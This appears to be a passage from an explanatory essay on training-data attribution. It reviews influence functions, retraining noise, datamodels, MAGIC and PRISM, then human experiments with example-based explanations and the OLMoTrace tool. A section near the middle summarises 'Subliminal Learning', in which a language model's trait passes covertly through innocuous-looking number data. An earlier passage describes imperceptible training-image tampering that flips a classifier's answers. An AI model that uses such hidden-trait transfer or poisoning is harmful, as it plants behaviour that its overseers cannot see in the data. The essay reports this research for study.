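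Suppose the model is a single number, the average bill length of four herons with bills of 11, 12, 12 and 17 centimetres. The average is 13. If the loss is half the squared error, H equals 1, and the formula predicts that removing the longest bill will lower the average by (17 − 13)/4 = 1. The other three bills average 11.67, so the true drop is 1.33. The estimate is off because the formula assumes a small change to the data, and removing one bird in four is a large change. With 55,000 birds, the error would be negligible.

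For a network with millions of parameters, the Hessian H is too large to invert. Koh and Liang therefore iteratively approximate the product of H⁻¹ and the test gradient. They do this once per test input and then multiply the result by each training example's gradient.

The training examples that matter by this measure often don't look like the test image. In a classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s, many of the training images that hurt the prediction for a 7 were also 7s, but drawn so differently that they lowered the model's confidence. In another experiment, two classifiers correctly labelled the same photograph of a fish. One was a support vector machine that compared pixels, and a training image's influence fell with its distance from the test image, as it would in a nearest-neighbour method. The other was a trained image network with a new last layer, and some of the training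 images that most helped it recognise the fish were photographs of dogs.

Influence can also reveal a problem that is hard to see in a model's weights. Koh and Liang trained a simple model on the records of 20,000 diabetic patients to predict which ones would return to hospital, after deliberately removing 20 of the 24 children under ten. Three of the four remaining children had returned, and the model misjudged many children in the test set. The weights did little to identify the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger weight than the one marking a patient as a child. But for a misjudged child, the four remaining children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient.

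### Comparing the estimates with retraining

Koh and Liang compared their influence estimates with the measured effects of removing training images. The estimates closely matched the measurements for a linear classifier of handwritten digits. For a small convolutional network with 2,616 parameters, the correlation was 0.86 across the 100 most influential images. However, after removing an image, they continued training this network from its finished parameters rather than retraining it from scratch.

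Influence estimates were less accurate for larger networks. In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) removed, one at a time, the 40 training images estimated to have the most influence on a test image, and after each removal continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual effects, which is 1 if the estimates put the images in the right order and about 0 if the order is no better than random. All of these networks were trained with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters.

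| Network | Digits: test image with highest loss | Digits: test image with median loss | CIFAR-10: highest loss | CIFAR-10: median loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small network (2,600 parameters) | 0.87 | 0.82 | Not tested | Not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.46 |
| VGG-13 | 0.44 | 0.18 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.26 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.09 |

On ImageNet, the correlations for two test images were below 0.15, but it is unclear how much of this was due to inaccurate estimates. When Basu and colleagues trained the ImageNet network for two more passes through the data without removing anything, the loss on one of the two test images fell by 0.679. They point out that such changes can hide the effect of removing one image from 1.2 million, and suggest removing groups of images instead.

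The formula assumes that the training loss has a single lowest point and that training reached it. Linear classifiers with a penalty on large weights can meet these conditions, but deep networks generally do not. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources:

1. **Starting point.** A large network has many equally good solutions, and retraining from scratch may reach a different one from continuing with the trained parameters. Influence functions describe the second case.
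2. **Damping.** H often has no inverse, so programs add a small constant λ to its diagonal. This has the same effect as penalising movement away from the trained parameters.
3. **Unfinished training.** Developers usually stop before the loss reaches its minimum. Some of the change after retraining then comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.
4. **Linear approximation.** The formula extends a rate of change in a straight line.
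5. **Approximate inversion.** The program only estimates the product with H⁻¹.

The starting point, damping and unfinished training accounted for most of the mismatch in every deep network the team tried. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions give a fairly accurate answer to a different question: how would the trained model change if one raised its loss on z while keeping its other predictions and its parameters close to their current values? If θˢ denotes the current parameters, the answer is the θ that minimises

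$$\frac1n \sum_{i=1}^{n} D\big(f(\theta,x_i),\, f(\theta^s,x_i)\big) \;-\; \frac1n L(z,\theta) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert \theta-\theta^s\rVert^2 ,$$

where D measures how far the model's output on each training example has moved. They call this the proximal Bregman response function, or PBRF. To compare it with retraining, they trained several networks on a tenth of the standard digits and removed 20 random images, one at a time. The table shows the rank correlation of the influence estimates with each kind of result.

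| Network | Retrained from scratch | Continued from trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network with two hidden layers | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG-13 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

With only 20 removals, a correlation must exceed about 0.44 in absolute value to be distinguishable from zero, and none of the results for retraining from scratch do. The PBRF is a reasonable target for some purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples, but it is less useful to someone who wants to contest a decision by asking what the model would have decided if it had never trained on certain records.

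Later work on language models has mostly adopted the PBRF as its target. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) estimates it with EK-FAC, which makes H manageable by treating each layer separately and describing its curvature with much smaller matrices. EK-FAC has since become a standard baseline.

### Randomness between training runs

Two training runs on the same data give different models because each starts from random parameters and usually processes the examples in a random order. If the second run leaves out one heron example, the difference between the models reflects both the removal and this randomness.

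Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, measured how large the random part is. They trained models repeatedly on many random subsets of a training set, then divided the variance between runs on the same subset by the variance that came from changing the subset. This ratio, λ, was 3.43 for a small ResNet on CIFAR-10, 0.19 for the language model BERT on a question-answering task and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. In other words, for a typical CIFAR-10 photograph, chance had more than three times as much effect on the output as the choice of training data. (This λ is unrelated to the damping constant.)

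Random variation makes even perfect attributions look wrong. If an attribution method has a true correlation of ρ with the average result of retraining, and researchers average R runs per subset, they will measure a correlation of about

$$\rho_R = \frac{\rho}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}} .$$

Setting ρ to 1 gives the highest score that a perfect method could expect:

| Model and data | One run per subset | Five runs | Twenty runs |
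|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| GPT-2, Wikipedia text | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| BERT, question answering | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These ratios are for subsets that differ by many examples. The effect of removing a single image is much smaller, so chance should matter even more. The near-zero correlations for retraining from scratch could therefore reflect bad estimates, noisy retraining or both. Vary and colleagues show how to estimate the noise from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which cuts the number of training runs needed by a factor of two to five.

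There are two ways to define the effect of removing a training example. The first is to ask what a model trained without the example would do on average, over many random runs. The second is to fix the random choices and ask what this particular run would have produced without the example. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) distinguishes the two and uses the second. The second also seems better for explaining a decision, since the person affected was judged by one model rather than an average of many.

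### Datamodels and newer methods

A datamodel predicts a model's output from the list of examples it trained on. Ilyas and colleagues, who introduced the idea in 2022, trained a very large number of networks on random subsets of a dataset and fitted a linear function to the results:

$$\hat f(S) = w_0 + \sum_{i \in S} w_i ,$$

where S is the subset and wᵢ is the estimated effect of including example i. The procedure resembles LIME, but it leaves out training examples instead of patches of an image. Since the weights come from actual retraining, they don't depend on assumptions about the shape of the loss, but the method is far too expensive for large models.

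Datamodels also led to the usual test for cheaper methods, the linear datamodeling score:

1. Choose many random subsets of the training set.
2. Retrain the model on each subset, preferably several times, and average its output for one test input.
3. Use the attribution method to predict the output for each subset, typically by adding up the scores of the examples in it.
4. Calculate the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, then average it over many test inputs.

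The biggest advance in predicting the results of retraining was *MAGIC* (2025). With the random choices fixed, a training run is one long calculation from the data to the final model. MAGIC works backwards through it to find exactly how the output would respond to a small change in the weight of each training example, a derivative called a metagradient. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), computing a metagradient takes about as much computation as training the model, and it predicts the effects of removing training data almost perfectly. One metagradient can be used to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data, but only for a single test input.

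MAGIC avoids most of the problems that Bae and colleagues identified because it follows the actual training run and doesn't require training to have reached a minimum. It still extrapolates linearly from a rate of change, so training must respond smoothly to small changes in the data. *MathaMAGICal* reports that whether the attributions are valid depends on the training recipe. The method also requires control over training, so most outsiders can't use it. Where it works, a developer can find which examples an ordinary network's decision depends on without building prototypes into the network.

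*Enhancing Training Data Attribution with Representational Optimization* (2025) takes an approach closer to nearest neighbours. Its method, AirRep, trains an encoder so that similarity between representations predicts the effect of retraining. The test retrained a half-billion-parameter language model on 100 random subsets for each evaluation dataset. Predictions from earlier methods based on similarity between representations had low correlations with the actual results. Similarity in an ordinary latent space therefore appears to be a poor guide to what retraining would change, which is a reason for caution about classifiers that explain their decisions by showing similar examples.

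### Deleting training examples from a wrapper box

Su and colleagues ran a removal test on their wrapper boxes, which put a simple classifier on top of a language model's stored representations. For each test text, they looked for a set of training texts whose removal would flip the prediction.

Their search deletes training texts that have the predicted label, closest first, until the prediction changes, then tries to shrink the deleted set. They compared it with two algorithms that Yang and colleagues published in 2023 for logistic regression, a standard linear classifier. The faster one uses influence functions to choose the texts. In the table, coverage is the share of test texts for which a method proposed a set, and correctness is the share for which removing that set flipped the prediction. The median size covers only sets that flipped the prediction.

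| Classifier and search | Toxic speech: coverage | Correctness | Median size | Inference: coverage | Correctness | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, Yang's fast method | 27.45% | 27.13% | 51 | 89.83% | 0.39% | 76,446.5 |
| Logistic regression, Yang's slow method | 27.45% | 26.49% | 33 | 89.83% | 0.11% | 2 |
| Decision tree | 12.02% | 12.02% | 24 | 3.23% | 3.23% | 89 |
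| L-means | 100% | 100% | 6,377 | 100% | 100% | 140,523 |
| Nearest neighbours | 100% | 100% | 211 | 100% | 100% | 77.5 |

The perfect scores for nearest neighbours were guaranteed, because if a program keeps deleting "toxic" texts from the store, "benign" texts must eventually win the vote. The comparison with Yang's methods is also uneven, because those methods were designed for two classes and the inference task has three. On toxic speech, where they apply, they rarely proposed a set, but the fast method's proposals worked about 99% of the time. Su and colleagues suspect the low coverage comes from the imbalance between toxic and benign texts. Yang and colleagues had lowered their decision threshold for one unbalanced dataset, but Su and colleagues kept the standard threshold here.

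A nearest-neighbour wrapper box bases its answer on only five texts, but in the median toxic-speech case, 211 texts had to be removed before the answer changed. The five neighbours fully explain how the wrapper box calculated its answer, yet removing them would usually leave the answer unchanged, because the next five take their place and usually have the same label. To flip a two-class vote, three of the five nearest texts must have the opposite label, so all but two of the same-label texts that are closer than the third opposite-label text have to be removed.

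This was also a mild version of the test, because Su and colleagues state that they fine-tuned the encoder on all the training data and did not retrain it after deleting texts. "Retraining" here means refitting the simple classifier or, for nearest neighbours, repeating the vote. The 211 deleted texts therefore still influenced every distance through the encoder. If the encoder were retrained too, deleting a smaller set might be enough, or deleting the 211 might no longer work. Yadav and Chaudhuri did retrain whole networks, but they tested ordinary networks, not nearest-neighbour classifiers, so a strict test of wrapper boxes has yet to be done.

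### PRISM's attribution test

Ley and colleagues tested whether PRISM, their language model with a prototype layer before the output, makes training data attribution cheaper. They use the influence formula but take derivatives only with respect to the prototypes P:

$$S(s \to q) = \nabla_P L_q^{\top}\, H_P^{-1}\, \nabla_P L_s ,$$

where s is a position in the training text, q is the prediction to explain and H_P is the curvature with respect to the prototypes. Each training position activates only a few prototypes, so a program can store a short record for every position in advance and look up the records when a question comes in.

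In a test with a 124-million-parameter model on TinyStories, scoring from stored records was 470 times as fast as EK-FAC on the same GPU. Nearly all of the speedup came from storing the records, since the version without them was only about twice as fast as EK-FAC. A simplified version of the stored scores kept roughly 80% of the training stories that the full prototype calculation ranked in its top 5%.

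There is much less evidence that the scores are correct. Ley and colleagues measured how far PRISM's top-ranked stories overlapped with EK-FAC's for five query contexts, averaging over four to eight words in each. The overlap was substantial, and it grew when the scores accounted for curvature. But they describe EK-FAC as a reference, "not as ground truth", and they did not remove any stories and retrain. Two methods built on the same formula may share its errors, so their agreement is weak evidence about what retraining would do.

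Ley and colleagues say that retraining measures something different from their scores. The scores describe the finished model, in which a training example and a prediction share certain prototypes. Retraining would also change the layers below, which determine which prototypes become active. This distinction is fair, but it means that the 470-fold speed-up is for computing scores whose link to strict counterfactual dependence remains untested. Ley and colleagues list retraining studies as an important next step.

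### Decisions that depend on rare examples

How often does a decision depend on a single training example at all? Vitaly Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang studied this in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (2020). They trained thousands of image classifiers, each on a random 70% of a dataset, so every picture was missing from about 30% of the training sets. They then gave each training picture a memorisation score:

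$$\text{mem}(i) = \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ in the training set}] - \Pr[\text{correct on } i \mid i \text{ left out}] .$$

If networks correctly label a photograph of a heron 95% of the time whether or not they trained on it, the photograph's score is 0. If they correctly label an unusual photograph 90% of the time after training on it and 10% of the time otherwise, its score is 0.8.

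Ordinary pictures scored near zero, while those with high scores were mainly unusual, ambiguous or mislabelled. Removing memorised pictures lowered test accuracy more than removing the same number at random, so some of the unusual pictures were useful. Feldman and Zhang also searched for test pictures whose classification depended strongly on whether a single training picture was included, and found that the two pictures usually looked very alike.

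They also checked whether retraining only the last layer would reveal the same dependence. It largely did not, because most of the memorisation took place in the encoder. Removal tests on a wrapper box leave the encoder unchanged, so they could miss the cases in which a single example matters most.

Deliberate tampering can make a decision depend on very few training examples. Koh and Liang retrained only the last layer of a network on 1,800 pictures of dogs and fish. They then separately attacked each of the 591 test pictures that the network had classified correctly. Changing one training picture, too slightly for a person to notice, flipped the answer for 335 of them, and changing ten flipped all but one. Koh and Liang expect such attacks to be harder with larger training sets.

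### Image generators that depend on no single picture

Dai and Gifford (2026) found that diffusion models depend less on single training examples as the training set grows (*Outputs of generative diffusion models are often unattributable*, *Nature Communications*). Diffusion models generate a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise in steps. They are not classifiers, but the experiment is one of the most thorough leave-one-out tests of any kind of model.

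For each generated picture y, Dai and Gifford asked what the model would have produced from the same starting noise if one unit of training data had been missing. A unit could be one picture, all pictures of one person or all works by one artist. If y′ᵢ is the picture generated without unit i, the counterfactual radius of y is the largest change that any single omission causes:

$$\text{CR}(y) = \max_i \; d(y, y'_i) .$$

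Each generator is an ensemble, a group of separately trained networks whose outputs are averaged, because retraining a model for every omission would have been impractical. With six networks, each artist's work can be used to train a different set of three, which allows for 20 artists. To see what the generator would do without one artist, the program discards the three networks trained on that artist's work. Every other artist's work was used to train at least one of the remaining three. Twelve networks, with each artist's work assigned to six, would be enough for 924 artists.

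Across 24 such generators, trained on 256 to 162,770 pictures, the average radius fell as the training set grew, whether a unit was a picture, a person or an artist. It also fell when every omission removed the same fraction of the data, so the trend does not arise merely because one picture is a smaller share of a larger set. Dai and Gifford also tested black-and-white digits, where two pictures can match exactly. Of 3,731 generated digits, 14 stayed identical whichever training picture was missing.

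Averaging many networks might hide the effect of any one picture, so Dai and Gifford trained 1,282 single diffusion models from scratch, covering every way to leave out one digit from a set of 256 and from another of 1,024. The radius was again smaller for the larger set. This supports the trend, but only for very small training sets.

They also tested attribution by resemblance, which nearest-neighbour explanations rely on. For each generated picture, they found the most similar training picture, removed its unit and generated the picture again. If the removed unit still contained the closest match to the new picture, it could not have caused the resemblance. After adjusting for random changes, they found that false attributions became more common as training sets grew. For example, a generator trained on 50,000 artworks produced a picture whose closest match was *View of Castel Gandolfo*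 by the eighteenth-century painter Thomas Jones. Removing all of Jones's work left the generated picture largely unchanged.

Dai and Gifford suggest that large training sets contain the same useful features many times over, so other pictures can make up for any missing one. They expect this to apply to other kinds of models too, because the redundancy is in the data. That would fit Feldman and Zhang's finding that classifiers depend mostly on unusual pictures, which have few substitutes. Earlier research found exceptions in large generators too, which produce near-copies of training pictures at a rate of about one in a million.

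The results concern single units and do not rule out attribution to larger groups. Dai and Gifford note that researchers usually evaluate attribution methods by removing large parts of the training set, as in the linear datamodeling score. A method can therefore do well on such a test even if no single example has a noticeable effect.

### Training data that do not resemble their effect

Conversely, a model's behaviour can depend on data that look unrelated to it. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed this in *Subliminal Learning* (2025). They instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. After filtering out anything except numbers, they fine-tuned a second copy of the original model on the sequences, without the instruction. When asked for its favourite animal, the second model chose owls more than 60% of the time, up from 12% before fine-tuning. Numbers from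 a model without the instruction had no such effect.

The preference did not generally pass between models that had started with different parameters. Cloud and colleagues explain that training one model to imitate another's output moves the first model's parameters towards the second's, whatever the output is about. If the two started with the same parameters, this can transfer traits unrelated to the text. So the numbers caused the preference for owls, but a person who looked through them for an explanation would find nothing about owls or any other animal.

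The same thing happened with a small image classifier. Cloud and colleagues trained one network to recognise handwritten digits and gave it a few extra outputs that did not correspond to any digit. They then trained a second network, with the same initial parameters, to copy only those extra outputs on images of random noise. The second network then classified more than half of the test digits correctly, although its training set contained no pictures of digits.

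## Experiments with people

Removal tests can show that a prediction depends on a training example without anyone looking at the example. But designers display examples because they expect that seeing them will help people understand, predict or correct the classifier.

Most experiments test whether explanations help people correct the classifier. Participants see an input, the classifier's answer and an explanation, and decide whether the answer is right. A useful explanation should lead them to accept right answers and reject wrong ones. The usual failure is over-reliance, where participants accept wrong answers because the classifier gave them.

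### Why people accept a match

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 online studies with 50 people each. They compared two prototype networks, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, with saliency maps from Grad-CAM and from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small image regions. The main studies used the CUB bird photographs and hid the species names, so participants had to rely on the explanations.

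In one task, participants saw a single prediction and said whether they believed it. In the other, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its own explanation, and tried to pick the correct one. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time in this second task.

| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Right answer picked from four |
|---|---|---|---|
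| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

The last column covers only photographs that the network had classified correctly. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the right species 26.4% of the time and people using BagNet 32.0%, both close to guessing.

Kim and colleagues attribute the high numbers in the third column to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for a claim one has already been given. Prototype displays seem to encourage this bias. When ProtoPNet mistakes one sparrow for another, it shows the user the parts of the photograph that it matched to the wrong species, so the user has to check the classification using the same evidence that led to the mistake.

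However, the study can't show that the explanations caused people to believe wrong predictions, because no group judged the predictions without explanations. Such a group would have had nothing to judge, since the species names were hidden. ProtoPNet did better than the study's overall message suggests. People believed its right predictions 19.6 points more often than its wrong ones, compared with only 5.2 points for Grad-CAM. But Grad-CAM did much better than ProtoPNet when people chose among four options, so the better explanation depends on the task.

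Participants saw simplified versions of the prototype explanations. After pilot studies, Kim and colleagues removed the similarity scores and weights from ProtoPNet's display. For ProtoTree, which makes up to ten decisions per photograph, they showed participants the network's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects that hiding the scores and sorting the prototypes by class is the opposite of how many of these networks work. It also considers people's detailed ratings of vague qualities unreliable. The first objection is fair, but it also raises a problem for the networks' designers, because an explanation that people can use only after someone has simplified it no longer shows the whole computation.

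Participants also rated how similar each prototype looked to the matching part of the photograph. For ProtoTree, the correlation between their ratings and the network's scores was 0.06. For ProtoPNet, the two rank correlations were −0.25 and −0.52, neither distinguishable from zero. The reported p-values imply only about ten data points for each correlation, so a moderate link could have gone undetected. Still, people and networks disagreed about similarity on unaltered photographs, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues had needed an attack to make a network match a bird's head to its stomach.

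Participants still preferred a model with explanations. On average, they would choose one without explanations only if it were 6.2 points more accurate for a low-risk use, or 10.9 points more accurate for a high-risk one. Single ProtoPNets lose at most 3.5 points on cropped birds, so many of these participants would presumably accept that loss in exchange for explanations. Their preference is not evidence that the explanations would help them catch mistakes.

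### Nearest neighbours against saliency maps

To compare explanations fairly, an experiment should keep the classifier the same and include a group that sees no explanation. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, did both. Their 320 lay participants judged a ResNet-34's labels, either for general ImageNet photographs or for photographs of 120 dog breeds. Everyone saw the network's confidence, and most groups saw one more thing:

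- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from extremal perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the answer
- a map of the most noticeable object, from a program that never consulted the classifier
- the three nearest training photographs of the predicted class.

| Shown besides the confidence | ImageNet: correct judgements | Dogs: correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.44% | 61.71% |
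| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Map of the most noticeable object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.08% | 57.20% |

On ImageNet, the neighbours helped people notice obvious differences. In one example, the network classified a bee-eater as a lorikeet, and the training photographs showed lorikeets with a blue and orange pattern that the bird in the picture lacked. On dog images, the neighbours made people less accurate, because a wrongly predicted breed often looked almost identical to the right one.

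The dog results also depend on an unusual mix of pictures. The network had misclassified two-thirds of them, half of those because the researchers had altered the pixels to fool it. Someone who rejected every label would have scored about 67%, better than any of the dog groups. When the researchers left out the altered pictures and weighted the rest to match the normal mix, people shown neighbours scored highest on dogs, at 82.88%. A simple rule that accepts every label above a confidence threshold scored 81.14%. Showing people the three photographs can therefore help or hurt, depending on how often and in what way the classifier is wrong.

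The third map in the list contains no information about the classifier, yet people did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. Doing well at this task is therefore not evidence that an explanation is faithful. This applies to the neighbours too, because ResNet-34 stores no examples and the researchers looked up the photographs afterwards. The photographs could help participants check a bird's name, but they had no part in the classifier's choice of it.

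Technical scores were no better at predicting usefulness. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared people's accuracy with three measures of how well a map locates the object, including the brightest-pixel test that Nishankar and colleagues later used, and found no correlation above 0.22. In a follow-up with machine-learning researchers, neighbours again led to higher accuracy on ImageNet, with 76.67% for the six people who saw them and 68.00% for the five who saw Grad-CAM, but eleven people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

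### Matched patches

Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen (2022), in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy*, tested classifiers that do use nearest neighbours to decide. The simplest takes a vote among the 20 nearest training photographs. Two others start with the 50 nearest, re-rank them by their five best pairs of matching patches, and let the top 20 vote. The display shows up to five neighbours, with boxes around the matching patches for the re-ranking classifiers.

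The experiment had 709 participants, about 60 for each combination of method and dataset. On birds, people caught 33.22% of the simple nearest-neighbour classifier's mistakes, 41.22% of an ordinary network's mistakes with no explanation, and 53.45% of the mistakes made by the better of the two patch-matching classifiers. When the researchers hid this last classifier's boxes but still showed its neighbours, overall accuracy fell from 69.72% to 65.72%, so the boxes seem to help. The boxes also made people more suspicious in general. People who saw them accepted 85.99% of right answers, compared with 89.87% for people with no explanation.

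On ImageNet, the boxes made no significant difference, and the group without explanations did best, at 81.56%. The other groups scored between 75.76% and 78.87%. But the groups did not all judge the same classifier, so some may have faced mistakes that were easier to spot, as Nguyen, Taesiri and Nguyen acknowledge. The comparison with and without boxes is more reliable because the classifier was the same.

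The display also left out the neighbours that had voted for other species, whose votes showed up only as a lower confidence figure. If 12 of the 20 neighbours were herons and 8 were egrets, the user would see five herons and "60%". Su and colleagues had warned that showing only some of the examples behind a decision can mislead, and this display omitted the examples most likely to change a user's mind.

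Giving people more control over the model did little to improve their accuracy. In *Allowing humans to interactively guide machines where to look* (2024), 18 machine-learning experts could direct the model's attention to parts of the picture and see its new prediction. They judged 73.57% of cases correctly, compared with 72.68% with a fixed display.

### Showing the rival classes

Showing people examples of the other likely answers is a more direct remedy for confirmation bias. In *PCNN*, Nguyen, Chen and colleagues (2023) showed 33 people five training photographs of the predicted bird species, and showed another 27 people one photograph from each of the five most likely species. Both groups then judged whether the prediction was right.

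| | Five photographs of the predicted species | One photograph from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong predictions rejected | 22.28% | 49.31% |
| Right predictions accepted | 90.99% | 79.78% |
| All judgements correct | 54.55% | 64.58% |

Participants who saw only the predicted species had no way of knowing that a nearly identical tern existed. When the screen also showed rival species, participants caught more than twice as many of the classifier's mistakes, but they also rejected more of its correct answers.

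The ten-point gain depends on the test's high error rate, since about half the predictions shown were wrong. The classifier itself is wrong on only 11.41% of the birds. If people behaved the same way at that error rate, about 83% of their judgements would be correct with photographs of the predicted species and 76% with photographs of the rivals. Accepting every prediction would be correct 88.59% of the time. At that error rate, showing the rivals is worthwhile only if missing a mistake is more than about three times as bad as rejecting a right answer. That could well be true for a cancer scan but is unlikely for a birdwatching app.

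Photographs of rival species also reflect more of this system's computation. An ordinary network first scores the species. A second network then compares the input with the nearest training photograph from each of the ten most likely species and adjusts the scores, which raises accuracy from 85.83% to 88.59%. The five photographs on the screen are half of those the second network uses. Nguyen, Chen and colleagues point out that they don't explain the first network's scores.

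### How the model did on similar cases

People can also use examples to judge how reliable the model is on cases like the one they are considering. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) asked 13 people to guess from census data whether someone earned over $50,000, and another 13 to guess a person's profession from a short biography. Each participant judged 16 cases alone, then the same cases with a model's prediction. Half of the predictions came with LIME scores for the input's features, and the other half with the two nearest training cases, including their true labels and the model's predictions for them.

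| Task | No help | Prediction and LIME | Prediction and two examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 61.1% | 60.6% | 71.1% |
| Profession | 60.0% | 64.4% | 71.2% |

The model was right on 62.5% of the cases, so people did better with examples than they or the model did alone. Chen, Liao and colleagues call the numbers exploratory because the groups were small, and most participants had experience with machine learning. Nobody saw the prediction without an explanation, so the study compares two explanations but doesn't measure how much either helped beyond the prediction alone.

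Recordings of participants thinking aloud suggest why the examples helped. One participant said highlighted words made them "think less". With examples, people tended to form their own view of the case first, and reading a neighbour sometimes helped them notice a clue they had missed. They also became suspicious when the model had misjudged the neighbours.

That suspicion was well founded. Among the cases the model got wrong, participants reached the right answer in 20 of the 23 where it had also misclassified both neighbours, but in only 9 of the 33 where it had classified both correctly. The model never misclassified both neighbours of a case it got right. So much of the benefit appears to come from the model's record on similar cases rather than from the resemblance. ProtoPNet's display shows matching training photographs but not whether the network classified them correctly, which a designer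 could easily add.

Not every experiment favours examples. Chen, Liao and colleagues cite one by Wang and Yin in which feature scores were better at helping people decide when to rely on a model. Su and colleagues mention three studies, including that one, in which people preferred other explanations, and object that none of the systems tested gave faithful examples. But the same objection applies to some of the best results in favour of examples, because the random forests in this experiment and the ResNet-34 in the earlier one did not use the neighbours that people saw. To test whether faithful examples help people more than unfaithful ones, an experiment could show both kinds for the same predictions.

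### Clinicians

Bird photographs and online volunteers are far from the high-stakes decisions Rudin had in mind. The test of a prototype network that comes closest to such decisions uses electroencephalograms (EEGs), recordings of the brain's electrical activity that hospitals use to monitor critically ill patients for seizures and similar patterns that may also cause harm. In *Improving Clinician Performance in Classifying EEG Patterns on the Ictal–Interictal Injury Continuum*, Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2024) built a network that compares a new recording with prototypes, which are real recordings from earlier patients. Some prototypes represent a single pattern and others a mixture of two.

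Eight medical professionals completed the study, including a nurse, an EEG technician and doctors from several specialties. None was an EEG expert. Each sorted the same 100 recordings into six categories twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. Some had help in the first round and the rest in the second. All eight were more accurate with help, averaging 71% compared with 47% without it.

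In the round with help, the screen showed a similar prototype next to a bar chart of the network's predictions. Nobody saw the chart alone, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the prototype from that of the predictions. A participant who ignored the prototype and always chose the tallest bar would also have improved if the network was more accurate than they were. Agreement between participants rose from 47% to 62%, which could mean that they understood the recordings better or were following the same advice. A third round with only the bar chart would have shown how much the prototype added.

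The 71% also combines recordings the network got right with ones it got wrong, but the usual argument for these systems is that they help people catch mistakes. *This EEG Looks Like These EEGs* (2026), which introduces a nearest-neighbour model for detecting signs of epilepsy, argues that doctors who can't understand a model's reasoning can't use their expertise to spot its errors. To test this, researchers would have to report how often doctors reject the model's wrong answers, as the bird experiments did with their participants.

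Broader evidence from medicine is mixed. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* reviewed 57 studies, 11 of which reported that clinicians' trust matched the system's competence. Three of those 11 still found some over-reliance or confirmation bias, particularly when explanations were very reassuring or time was short. One study in the review varied whether the system's recommendations were right, and found that clinicians were better at judging them with explanations than without.

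*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, a study of clinicians' trust and reliance, cites researchers who prefer thorough testing of medical models to explanations of them. It also cites work in which explanations failed to reveal that a model relied on spurious correlations. Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment showed that prototype displays have the same weakness.

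## Language models released with training-data tracing

Two organisations now offer language models that display training text beside their answers. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit, released OLMoTrace in April 2025 for its OLMo models. Guide Labs, which helped develop PRISM, released Steerling-8B in February 2026 and opened Clarity, a chat platform that runs on it, to invited users that June. OLMoTrace finds training documents that contain the same words as the answer. Steerling-8B's trace finds training passages with a similar meaning, and a separate display breaks each answer into named concepts.

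### OLMoTrace: the same words

Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025), in *OLMoTrace*, describe a search through a model's entire training set. For OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, that means 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The program works as follows:

1. Find the longest stretches of the answer that appear word for word in the training set.
2. Keep the most distinctive ones, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer. Long stretches with rare words count as distinctive.
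3. Retrieve up to ten documents for each stretch. If more than ten contain it, pick ten at random.
4. Rank the documents by how well their vocabulary matches the whole conversation.

Reading trillions of tokens for every answer would take too long, so the program sorts the training text in advance. It lists every position in the text alphabetically by the words that follow. To find the longest match starting at a given word in the answer, it looks up where the answer from that word onward would fall in this list. One of the two neighbouring entries always begins with the longest match. In a test on 98 conversations, the search took about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

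OLMoTrace searches the training data only after the model has generated its response, so the documents it retrieves play no part in computing that response. It provides visible resemblance in its strictest form, an exact match of words that anyone can check. It also proves that the training set contained those words, which users of most commercial models have no way to find out.

Liu and colleagues chose to match words because they expect that documents sharing wording with an answer are likely to have influenced it. They call this a heuristic, and warn that the matches "should not be interpreted as having a causal effect" on the output, or as supporting evidence or citations for it.

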